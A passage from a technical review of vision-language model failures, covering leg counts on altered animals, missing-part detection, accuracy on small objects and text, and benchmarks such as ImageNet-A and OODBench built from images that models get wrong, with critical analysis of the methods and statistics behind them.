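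Vo and colleagues got similarly small gains from telling models to ignore prior knowledge (1.9 points) and to check their answers (2.7 points). They also gave two models a much stronger hint, with mixed results. They showed the models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and told them that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. However, 68 of the 91 test animals had five legs, so a model that always copied "five" from the example would score 75%.

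With the same hint, the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual count fell from 97% to 13%. But its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and nearly 79% of its answers were now other wrong numbers. This is evidence against the idea that prior knowledge merely masks a correct count, because o4-mini still rarely gave the right number after the hint steered it away from the usual one.

**Reasoning.** Four open-weight models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Gemma-4, gained an average of 3.8 points when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This average comes from a single run with some randomness in the answers, so the figures for individual models are uncertain. CounterCount has no results for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on, and they might gain more.

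Reasoning did not help earlier closed models much when they counted legs. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini each counted correctly for fewer than 1% of the altered animals. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, scored 84.7% on chess pieces but 4.8% on legs. A model can check a chessboard square by square against the known starting position, but when it describes a dog's legs, it may repeat its original miscount.

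Across all subjects, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. The researchers call the decline overthinking, but models probably also reason for longer about harder questions. The decline therefore doesn't establish that extra reasoning causes errors.

**Attention.** When a language model produces an answer, it weights each visual token, and tokens with a higher weight have more influence. Correct answers in Qwen3-VL-8B went with 35% more weight on the counted parts than wrong ones, and in Gemma-3-4B with 20% more. To test whether the weights matter, Alzahrani and colleagues changed them directly in the parts of the model, called attention heads, that already focused most on the relevant region. For each token there, they replaced the attention score z with

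z′ = z + log α

where α was 2 or 3. Since the weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, α = 3 triples the weight of the region relative to everything else. If the legs had 2% of the total, they would now have 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98), or 5.8%. In some runs, the researchers also hid the rest of the picture from these heads.

Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average although the model received no new information, so some of what it needed must already have been in the visual tokens. The gain is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best. Small gains, such as the 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B, could be due to chance. The method requires someone to mark the relevant region first, so it can help to diagnose the problem but isn't a practical remedy.

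More attention to the relevant parts of an image does not always produce a correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B put high attention weights on all five rings of an Audi badge altered from the usual four, but still answered "4".

### Whether the count is in the image features

Vo and colleagues tested whether a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-S, internally encodes how many legs an animal has. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals and trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones using only the features from the model's image encoder. The classifier was 95.3% accurate. One trained on the last layer of the language model reached 89.1%. The complete VLM scored 49.7%, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

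This is the most direct evidence that a VLM can have the relevant information and fail to use it, but it has two weaknesses. The five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have detected traces of the edit instead of the extra leg. The classifier had also trained on thousands of examples of this one distinction, and the VLM had not.

A control with plain rectangles involved neither edited images nor knowledge of animals. The classifier distinguished four rectangles from five with 99.4% accuracy, but the VLM reached only 65.5%. Rectangles have no usual number, so this small VLM was poor at using its features even when prior knowledge could not interfere. Knowledge of animals seems to have made this existing weakness worse.

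Models trained specifically to count do much better on legs. Moondream-2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters, marks the position of each item and then counts the marks. It got 74.4% of the altered animals right, compared with 2.1% for the five large general models. Telling the general models to locate each leg before counting raised their mean accuracy only to 2.8%. Even a small model can avoid the usual answer if it is trained to locate what it counts, but this helps only with some subjects. Moondream scored 1.8% on game boards and zero on patterned grids.

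### Rare animals, missing parts

Generated pictures are an imperfect substitute for photographs, but their artificial look did not cause the failures, because the models did well on CounterCount's usual pictures, which came from the same generator. Flaws left by the edit could still matter, and CounterCount has no control edits to test for this by changing a picture without changing the count. But these flaws can't be the whole explanation, because models made the same kind of error on flags and game boards that Vo and colleagues drew with code.

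Five-legged dogs are so rare that miscounting their legs would hardly affect a model's overall accuracy in ordinary use, and relying on prior knowledge may even improve it. Suppose one dog in 1,000 has an unusual number of legs and a quick count is wrong for 2% of dogs. Among 100,000 dogs, the count will correctly detect 98 of the 100 unusual ones but will be wrong about 1,998 ordinary ones. Only 98 of the 2,096 counts other than four, or 4.7%, will be right. A model trained on such pictures will make fewer mistakes if it learns to answer "four" for every dog.

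The same habit of giving the usual answer is harmful when the task is to find exceptions. Inspectors check aircraft and finished products for missing parts, although usually nothing is missing. The models tested in CounterCount gave the usual answer most often when a part had been removed.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, provide the closest evidence for this kind of task. They erased one expected part, such as a drain hole, from each of 118 real pictures and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93–98% of the original pictures. For the edited pictures, they correctly answered "not visible" in only 44% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of cases. Sonnet 4.6 answered "hard to see" for 40% of the edited pictures and "clearly visible" for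 16%, so many of its wrong answers were hedged. An inspection system could send those cases to a person.

Guo and colleagues then gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that it had not found the part. Most scores rose, but the best was only 82%. Tools for cropping the picture and adjusting its contrast changed three models' scores by less than 5 points. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at the highest reasoning setting than with no reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result extends the evidence on reasoning to a closed model, but the pictures were few and selected, so they can't show how often such errors occur in practice.

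Studies have found that VLMs perform poorly at industrial inspection, but have not established that prior knowledge is the reason. *InspectVLM* (2025) compared VLMs with specialised vision models on wind turbines, solar farms and roofs, and concluded that VLMs were not accurate or reliable enough for industrial use. According to *ADClaw* (2026), locating fine defects precisely remains difficult even after training on industrial images. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) notes that a prompt can tell a model to look for scratches, but an inspector has to decide whether a particular mark on a particular material is acceptable.

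Defects may also be too small for a model to detect. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that most VLMs shrink images to 224 or 336 pixels on each side. This reduces a 640-pixel inspection image to about a third or half of its original width and height, and a small crack may disappear before the model can analyse it. The model can then miss the crack even if it doesn't expect the part to be intact.

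A picture of the intact part might help, and factories often have one. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which includes altered industrial objects and medical images, found that showing the original next to the altered version often improved accuracy when the change was easy to compare, though some models hardly benefited. But when the five models from 2025 were shown an original animal beside its altered copy and asked whether both had the same number of legs, they correctly answered "no" only 11.8% of the time. Researchers could test how much prior knowledge matters in inspection by comparing how well models detect real missing parts in photographs of products with how well they detect equally large defects in objects unfamiliar to them.

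## Size: questions about small objects

VLMs answer questions about small objects less accurately than questions about large ones. Models lose fine detail when they shrink the image, but this explains only part of the gap, because some models also do worse on small text that is still legible.

### Patches per object

LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches form a grid of 24 × 24 on an image of 336 × 336 pixels, so each patch measures 14 × 14 pixels. The area of an object in patches is its relative size s multiplied by the number of patches:

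patches = s × (image side / patch side)²

An object with a relative size of 0.5% therefore covers 0.005 × 576, or about 2.9 patches. If it is square, it measures about 24 × 24 pixels and touches four to nine patches, most of which also contain background. A bunch of keys that covers 0.2% of a kitchen photograph shrinks to about 17 × 13 pixels, little more than one patch.

At a higher input resolution, the same object covers more patches, but the amount of computation rises quickly because the encoder compares every patch with every other one. The table is based on 14-pixel patches.

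| Image side | Patches in the image | Patches covered by a 0.5% object | Comparisons, relative to 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 256 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 336 pixels | 576 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 448 pixels | 1,024 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 672 pixels | 2,304 | 11.5 | 16 |

Tiling reduces this computation. A system can cut a 672 × 672 image into four tiles of 336 × 336 and encode each one separately. The object still gets 11.5 patches, but the encoder makes only four times as many comparisons as for a single 336 × 336 image, instead of 16 times as many. The language model still receives four times as many visual tokens unless the system compresses them. The edge of a tile may also cut an object in two.

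Cropping devotes all the patches to one region. If a program cuts out the part of the photograph that shows the keys and enlarges it to 336 × 336 pixels, the keys can cover most of the 576 patches. Cropping from the original photograph also restores detail lost in shrinking. Enlarging the crop beyond its original resolution spreads the keys over more patches but adds no detail.

### Accuracy by size in TextVQA

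TextVQA is a set of questions about text in photographs, such as the brand name on a bottle. Text is useful for testing the effect of size because a model can't easily guess it from the rest of the scene. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) marked the location of each answer by hand and kept 4,370 questions whose subject appeared only once in the picture. They sorted these questions by the relative size of the box around the answer.

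They then asked every question again with both the photograph and a square crop around the answer, enlarged to the model's input size. In the table, each arrow goes from the accuracy with the photograph alone to the accuracy with the crop added.

| Model | Below 0.5% (773 questions) | 0.5% to 5% (2,411) | 5% or more (1,186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% → 55.8% | 19.6% → 52.0% | 36.3% → 45.7% |
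| InstructBLIP | 21.8% → 69.6% | 30.6% → 61.6% | 45.3% → 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% → 70.0% | 47.7% → 65.4% | 50.7% → 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% → 70.4% | 65.1% → 75.5% | 68.6% → 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% → 75.6% | 72.8% → 81.3% | 69.2% → 71.7% |

Without the crop, all five models were less accurate on the smallest text than on the largest. BLIP-2 lost two thirds of its accuracy. GPT-4o lost only 3.4 points and did best on medium-sized text.

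The comparison between groups cannot show that size causes the errors, because questions about small text might be harder for other reasons. The crop tests this by changing only the image, not the question or the correct answer. With the crop, four of the five models were more accurate on the smallest text than on the largest, and Qwen-VL was almost equally accurate on both, so the questions about small text were not harder in themselves.

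This is good evidence for a causal effect, but cropping changes more than the text's size. It also restores lost pixels, removes other text that might confuse the model, and shows where the answer is. These other effects may account for most of the gains for large text, which were between 2.5 and 9.4 points, although enlargement may also contribute, since text that covers 5% of a photograph can become up to 20 times larger in area. The gains for the smallest text were four to six times as large, so showing where the answer is probably accounts for only a small part of them. Separating the other effects requires a different experiment.

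### Finding the region automatically

A person drew the boxes for these crops, which is impractical in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's own attention could locate the relevant region. Some regions receive a lot of attention whatever the question, so they divided each region's attention during the actual question by its attention during a general request to describe the image. They then compared the total of these ratios inside the answer's box with the average total for other boxes of the same size.

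In four open models, the ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers conclude that the models usually locate small text but can't make it out. However, a ratio above 1 shows only that the region received more attention than average, which may not have been enough.

Three automatic methods choose a crop from the model's internal calculations:

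- Relative attention uses the ratio between the two prompts directly.
- Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the attention by a measure of how strongly each attention score affects the answer.
- The pure-gradient method measures how strongly each pixel affects the answer and ignores areas without edges, such as a blue sky.

Each method produces a map of important regions. A program slides windows of several sizes across the map and finds the best position for each size. It then picks the window that stands out most from its immediate surroundings and gives that part of the picture to the model as an extra image.

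The gradient-weighted method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all of TextVQA from 47.8% to 56.1%, a gain of 8.3 points. Hand-drawn crops raised accuracy about twice as much on nearly the same questions, by a weighted average of 16.8 points over the three size groups. On GQA, where most questions are about larger objects, accuracy hardly changed (60.5% to 61.0%). The methods add roughly one or two seconds per question on a graphics processor. They help less with counting and with relations between objects because they select only one region.

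This approach is limited on very large photographs, because shrinking them can make an object disappear entirely. On V*, a set of 191 questions about images that average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.4% without cropping and 47.6% with relative attention applied to the shrunken image. Accuracy rose to 62.3% when the researchers divided the original image into blocks and searched each one separately.

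For InstructBLIP, tiling the search improved the relative attention method by 3.7 points but made the two gradient methods about 5 points worse.

Cropping can also help models that already accept higher-resolution images. Relative-attention cropping raised the TextVQA score of LLaVA-NeXT, which accepts larger images than LLaVA-1.5, from 65.2% to 68.7%. Cropping can help as much as switching to a newer model with a higher resolution. On V*, the older LLaVA-1.5 with cropping scored slightly above the 58.1% that LLaVA-NeXT scored without it.

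### Detail, size, clutter and position

Small text usually differs from large text in more than size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, divided TextVQA into five equal groups by how large the answer appears in the photograph. Photographs in the group with the smallest answers contained 14.9 other pieces of text on average, compared with 7.6 in the group with the largest. Position also differs, because a large object nearly always covers part of the image's centre, while a small one can lie anywhere.

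To separate these factors, the researchers put random numbers of three, five or seven digits on a white background and asked five open models from 2023 to read them. They scored each answer by its similarity to the correct number, so an answer with one wrong digit got partial credit.

**Detail.** The researchers drew numbers at heights from 2 to 20 pixels and enlarged them all to the same size. In every model, scores rose steeply between 4 and 8 pixels and then levelled off, so poor image quality can't explain why models do worse on small text that is more than 8 pixels tall. The researchers themselves found the digits hard to read below 8 pixels.

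The researchers enlarged digits at this threshold up to 5.5 times. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B read the enlarged numbers better, especially the longer ones. LLaVA-1.5 changed less, and Qwen-VL-Chat was about as accurate on small digits as on large ones. This is the clearest evidence that size alone can matter, because the digits stayed in the centre and gained no detail.

Models probably read larger numbers better because larger numbers cover more patches. At the smallest size, three digits fit inside a single 14-pixel patch. When the researchers moved such a number sideways so that it straddled two patches, most models read it better, although its size had not changed. Fuyu-8B, which uses 30-pixel patches, was the exception.

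Moving a number up or down so that a patch boundary cut through it clearly helped only LLaVA-1.5. Such a cut goes through every digit, and the two patches are far apart in the sequence that the model processes. Performance therefore depends on more than how many patches the number covers.

All five models scored lower when the image contained up to nine other numbers. Qwen-VL-Chat made no mistakes with larger digits but lost 10 points with smaller ones, so clutter can worsen the effect of small size. In the TextVQA photographs, however, the researchers found no clear relation between accuracy and the amount of other text.

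With nine other numbers in the image, Qwen-VL-Chat's score varied by as much as 58 points depending on where the correct number was. Most of the models had trouble when it was on the right-hand side. A test that always puts small objects in the centre would miss these errors.

### V2R-Bench

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses animals, vehicles and arrows instead of text. Its benchmark, V2R-Bench, varies an object's position, orientation, size and background in separate tests. In the size test, objects range from half to a twentieth of the image's width. The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-4o.

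Fan and colleagues examined size in most detail with LLaVA. Its accuracy rose with object size until objects reached a tenth of the image's width and height, or 1% of its area, and then levelled off. They call this size a threshold of visual acuity, below which the model's answers become unreliable. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a grid of patches, and 1% of the area is about six patches.

The threshold should not serve as a general rule, because it comes from one model and two simple tasks. LLaVA-1.5 still correctly answered 39% of the TextVQA questions about text that covered less than 0.5% of the image. Accuracy on a benchmark can also level off because it is already close to chance, even if the model's ability to perceive objects is still getting worse.

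V2R-Bench also gives each model a robustness score, which can be misleading without its accuracy. One component is consistency. If M_v is the model's accuracy on version v of the images, M̄ is its average accuracy and N is the number of versions, then

consistency = 1 − √( Σ (M_v − M̄)² / N )

Consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracies across object sizes. Suppose model A is right 2% of the time at each of four sizes, and model B is right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time as objects shrink. A has a perfect consistency of 1 and B has about 0.89, even though B is far more accurate at every size.

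The overall robustness score combines consistency, the similarity of a model's answers across versions, and a rating by a language model. Similarity has the same flaw, since a model that gave the same wrong answer to every image would get full marks for similarity. The table shows the results for naming objects.

| Model | Accuracy, position test | Robustness, position test | Accuracy, size test | Robustness, size test |
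|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.6-mistral | 1.7% | 96.8 | 4.4% | 96.8 |
| Phi3.5-Vision | 6.2% | 95.5 | 7.9% | 100 |
| GLM4-V-9B | 14.1% | 95.3 | 38.1% | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 98.3 | 31.9% | 98.7 |

LLaVA1.6-mistral and GPT-4o differ by only 1.5 points in robustness to position, but GPT-4o names the object correctly 18 times as often. In the size test, Phi3.5-Vision has a perfect robustness score but is wrong more than 90% of the time. Accuracy at each size would be more informative than any single robustness score.

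Even the accuracies should be treated with caution, because GPT-4o named surprisingly few of these common animals and vehicles, fewer than a third. The prompt, "Identify the object in the image", may partly explain this, because a background such as a harbour contains other objects that a model could reasonably name. Seven of the eight published robustness scores for Qwen2-VL-7B are also identical to those for Molmo-7B-D, which suggests a copying error.

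### SOUBench

Newer models still have trouble with small objects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, tested 15 of these models with 18,204 multiple-choice questions about 3,034 driving, aerial and underwater images. All the questions in their benchmark, SOUBench, are about small objects, whereas inconspicuous objects are only one source of difficulty in OODBench. Models had to count, name or locate objects, or list their categories. Random guessing would score 25%.

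| Setting | Best model | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 65.6% (VLM-R1) | 61.2% | 84.9% |
| Aerial | 58.6% (InternVL3.5-14B) | 56.9% | 82.7% |
| Underwater | 63.7% (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| All images | 59.0% (GPT-5.2) | 59.0% | 82.5% |

The human scores probably come from a small sample, since they exactly match 297 correct answers to 360 questions about 60 images. The overall gap of 23.5 points is too large to be due to chance, but the results for single tasks are much less certain. In the underwater images, people chose the correct total number of small objects only 43% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2.

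Some mistakes may result from the definition of "small". Han and colleagues count an object as small if its area is at most 1,024 pixels, equivalent to a 32 × 32 square, and they give the models this definition. In a street scene with both near and distant cars, the correct count may include only the distant ones. A model that detects every car could still answer incorrectly if it misjudges which ones are small enough to count.

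The definition also does not account for relative size. An object of 1,024 pixels covers 1.7% of the smallest images in the benchmark but less than 0.01% of the largest. For the underwater questions, Han and colleagues shrank ordinary photographs until the animals met the limit. Shrinking did not change the animals' share of the image, so these questions test low resolution more than small relative size.

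The choice of tasks affects which model comes first. VLM-R1 leads on the driving images because it chose the correct coordinates for 90% of the objects it had to locate, compared with 46% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These differences may depend as much on how a model learned to write coordinates as on what it can see. Without the location task, GPT-5.2 would be ahead of VLM-R1 on the driving images, averaging 64.2% to VLM-R1's 60.8%.

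Bigger language models helped somewhat. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 was more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter version by 3.8 points on driving images, 3.8 on underwater images and 7.4 on aerial images. However, the 4-billion-parameter version did worse than the 1-billion-parameter version on driving images.

SOUBench has no matching questions about large objects, so it can't show how many of the errors are due to size. VLMs struggle to count even large parts. The benchmark still shows that good models from late 2025 made many mistakes in settings where small objects are common. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast ran without reasoning, and they or later models might do better if they could reason for longer or zoom in.

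### Unfamiliar objects or too few pixels?

Errors on small objects have two possible explanations. Captions mostly describe the main things in a picture, so the training data may contain few examples that connect words with small objects. In that case, small size is a distribution shift, and training on more small objects should help. Alternatively, the image that reaches the model may contain too little information about the object, which further training would not fix.

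The second explanation must be right for some of the text in TextVQA. Zhang and colleagues (2024) shrank the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, which left the smallest fifth of the answers covering only 26 to 80 pixels each. If digits must be about 8 pixels tall to be legible, a box of 80 pixels fits roughly two. A person could not read most of these answers in the shrunken copy either. People find such text easy only because they see the original photograph, so a fair comparison would also show them the version the model receives.

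Some models improved when the researchers enlarged legible digits without adding detail, so lost pixels can't explain the improvement. Either the digits had covered too few patches or the models had been trained on too little small text. Qwen-VL-Chat's good results point to training, because it was trained on about 25 million examples of text reading. But it also has a larger encoder than LLaVA-1.5 and accepts images of 448 × 448 pixels, so training may not explain its results.

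The TextVQA results have the same problem. Between the largest and smallest text, LLaVA-1.5 lost 11 points and Qwen-VL lost 12, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP each lost 24. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL had trained on questions from TextVQA, but they also had higher input resolutions.

Further training has so far improved models only slightly. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 11,226 additional examples with small objects, and its accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because the method changed only a small number of added parameters and the examples were descriptions that followed a fixed template. A model that had seen small objects throughout its original training might do much better.

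Fan and colleagues argue that the design of VLMs contributes more to the problem than a lack of data does. They found that adding varied images to the training data improved robustness only slightly. However, the results they report in figures are for reading coordinates and following a path, not for recognising small objects. They also acknowledge that they may have used too few examples.

They also looked for where information about the objects disappears. A simple classifier identified 44.2% of the objects using features from LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, but only 3.2% using features taken after the layer that converts them for the language model. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 65.9% at the same point. Some of the loss in LLaVA-1.5 may therefore occur after the encoder, although the converted features may still contain information that a simple classifier can't extract. These figures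 also combine different sizes, positions and backgrounds, so they don't show where a model loses information about small objects.

A more decisive experiment would compare three versions of each photograph:

- The first keeps the object at its original size in the shrunken image and blanks out everything else, which removes clutter and shows the model where to look.
- The second enlarges the object from that shrunken image, which adds patches but no detail.
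- The third enlarges the same region from the original photograph, which adds both patches and detail.

The difference in accuracy between the first two versions would measure the effect of having more patches, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of lost detail. Researchers could then train one of two otherwise identical models on many more small objects and repeat the test. If that model did as well on the first version as on the second, too little training on small objects would explain the effect of size. If it still did better on the enlarged objects, the patches themselves would be the more likely limit.

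## Images selected because models fail on them

The tests on small text and altered legs used images chosen for a property that a person can name. Researchers can also run a model over a large collection and keep the images it gets wrong. This efficiently finds weaknesses that nobody thought of testing. But the model used to select the images is bound to score badly on them, and so are models that make similar mistakes. Their scores therefore overstate how much unusual images reduce accuracy in general.

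### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unedited photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a classifier has no excuse for mixing up. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a glaring error, whereas confusing two similar breeds of terrier is not. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs that users had labelled on sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people share pictures of wildlife.
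2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a lynx.
4. They picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of these by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images across all categories.

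A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. But graduate students had also picked the photographs for clarity, so the selection raised the human score as well as lowering the models' scores.

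The photographs have no single property in common. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers noticed that classifiers often relied on the background, for example by associating snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Other errors seemed to come from colour or texture. Predictions for different frames of one swimming alligator included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Training a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its performance on the remaining 20%, which also suggests that the failures don't follow one simple pattern.

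### Why the score overstates the loss

Suppose researchers test model A on a random sample of 1,000 photographs of unusual dogs. It gets 800 right, and they publish the 200 failures as a benchmark. Model B has a similar design and also gets 800 of the 1,000 right, but 150 of its 200 errors are on photographs in the benchmark, so it gets only 25% of the benchmark right. Model C gets only 700 of the 1,000 right, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it gets about 70% of the benchmark right.

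| Model | Accuracy on the random sample | Accuracy on A's failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 25% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

If all three models score 95% on ordinary dogs, B's true drop on unusual dogs is 15 points, but the benchmark makes it look like 70. The benchmark also ranks C first, although C is the least accurate of the three on the random sample.

Real classifiers share many of their errors. The new ResNet-50 was not used to select the photographs, so its score of 2.17% shows that they are also hard for networks other than the two that were. A DeiT-base vision transformer, whose design is quite different, scored 28.2%. Shared errors probably also account for part of CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A in OpenAI's 2021 comparison, because the ResNet-101 it was compared with is much closer in design to the classifiers used to select the images.

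Selecting images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong also complicates the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that changing a network's architecture could help more than using ten times as much training data. More data raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%, while a redesigned and deeper network reached 22.4%. But a new design can gain on ImageNet-A just by making different mistakes from a ResNet-50, and that part of the gain would not appear on a random sample of images.

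For dragonflies, the filter kept 11% of the downloaded photographs. If a new ResNet-50 were right on 2% of those and, say, 95% of the rest, its accuracy on all the downloads would be about 85%. Accuracy on the kept photographs alone therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model will err on unusual images in use. Researchers could estimate accuracy on all the downloads by also testing models on a random sample of the discarded photographs.

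### How OODBench selects its questions

OODBench applies a similar idea to generative VLMs. Lin and colleagues wanted common objects that VLMs had probably learned poorly. Some of these objects are inconspicuous, meaning they are neither the picture's main subject nor closely related to it, such as a clock on the wall behind a birthday party. Others deviate from their usual form, such as a folded umbrella.

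The images come from COCO, from a similar collection called LVIS, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes recorded from cars. Human annotators had already labelled the objects. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions.

Two older VLMs, CLIP and BLIP-2, choose the items by scoring how well each image matches the name of each object in it. Lin and colleagues justify this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often an image x and a description c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

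PMI(x, c) = log( p(x, c) / (p(x) × p(c)) )

They show that an ideally trained contrastive model would give the score

f(x, c) = τ × PMI(x, c) + b(x)

where τ is a fixed scaling factor and b(x) depends only on the image. A low score should then mean that the picture provides little evidence for the object.

An object becomes a candidate if its score is below 0.05 or if some other class scores higher. Objects flagged by both models go into the hard set, and those flagged by only one go into the easy set. The researchers also inspected samples by hand.

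Both rules can flag objects that aren't unusual. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, only one can have the highest score. If it is the dog, the sofa becomes a candidate even if it is ordinary and in full view. With the fixed threshold, the same score can mean different things in two images, because b(x) shifts all the scores for an image up or down. Converting the scores to probabilities would remove this shift, but the other objects in the picture would then lower each object's probability, and ordinary objects in crowded scenes could fall below 0.05.

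Lin and colleagues also chose the settings partly by how badly VLMs did. They compared three thresholds on nuScenes using Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the ten models in the main test. The threshold they chose gave the largest difference between the easy and hard sets and the lowest accuracy on the hard set, though the accuracy was lower by less than half a point. They also tried one to four scoring models and chose two, the number with which most of the VLMs scored lowest. They interpret the lower accuracy as a sign that the selected images better match what is out-of-distribution for VLMs, but it may equally mean that the selection has become better at finding failures.

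### Accuracy and recall

The main test has two questions about each object, such as "Does this image contain a car?" and "Does this image not contain a car?" The correct answer is always "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Random guessing scores 50%, but a model that fails to detect the car and answers both questions accordingly gets both wrong.

The table shows results for seven of the ten models. Recall is how often a model answered "yes" when that was the correct answer. For the hard objects, this is the share that the model said were present.

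| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, easy set | Accuracy, hard set | Recall, ordinary | Recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 74.5% | 30.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 93.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 88.3% | 49.6% |
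| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 93.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 71.0% |

The published table appears to swap recall with precision (the share of "yes" answers that were correct) for DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For these two models, the recall figures above are the values the table lists as precision, because only those fit the accuracies.

Eight of the ten models lost 20 to 30 points on the hard set, and the other two lost slightly more. Recall fell by 24 to 44 points. Qwen2.5-VL was the only model that did better on the hard set than on the easy one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might lose less.

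LLaVA-NeXT's low recall on the hard set comes partly from a general tendency to answer "no", and not only from overlooking objects. It correctly answered about 85% of the questions whose answer was "no", but only 41.5% of those whose answer was "yes". GPT-4o was more even, at 59% and 71% respectively.

The comparison set may also exaggerate the losses. Lin and colleagues made it by pairing images with categories at random and removing the pairs that the selection had flagged. If some of the remaining pairs name an object that isn't in the image, the set includes questions such as whether there is a giraffe in a kitchen, which are easy for reasons unrelated to how usual an object looks.

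### Street scenes and fine categories

Losses were often larger in nuScenes, where the hard set includes vehicles, people and barriers seen from a car's front camera.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, hard set | Recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 88.8% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 81.4% | 59.0% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 76.1% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 82.7% | 36.2% | 41.8% |

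DeepSeek-VL2 failed to confirm about 91% of the hard objects. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores differed between the two street collections, at 57.6% on the hard questions from nuScenes and 75.4% on those from Cityscapes. The smaller 2-billion-parameter version did better on both, at 64.0% and 81.2%.

Some errors on nuScenes may come from the category names. Lin and colleagues rewrote the original labels in plainer English and dropped "debris" as unclear, but kept "Pushable/Pullable Object" and "Pedestrian using Personal Mobility Device". A model could recognise a wheelie bin and still answer no when asked whether the picture contains a pushable object. CLIP would probably also score such names low, so the selection may favour objects with awkward names as well as objects that are hard to see.

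On LVIS, which has much finer categories than COCO, all ten models scored below 50% on the hard set, though Qwen2-VL was only just below. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.1% to 41.7%. Models would score this low if they consistently overlooked the objects, but also if the labels were wrong or obscure, because a model that correctly rejected a bad label would lose both points. A human score would help to separate these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

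### Counting and comparing

Another test has three levels and uses images with at least two labelled categories. The model must say whether an object is present, then how many there are, and finally whether there are more of one kind than another. It earns a point at the third level only if it gets both the counting and the comparison right.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.8% on ordinary items to 76.4% on hard ones for presence, from 48.3% to 36.0% for counting, and from 30.8% to 24.4% for comparison. The drop in percentage points was largest for presence, the simplest question, and smallest for comparison, where the model already did badly on ordinary items. Gemini was the best at counting hard objects, at 42.8%. The low scores for counting and comparison are mostly evidence that these models counted poorly in general, and only partly that they struggled with hard objects.

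### Step-by-step prompting

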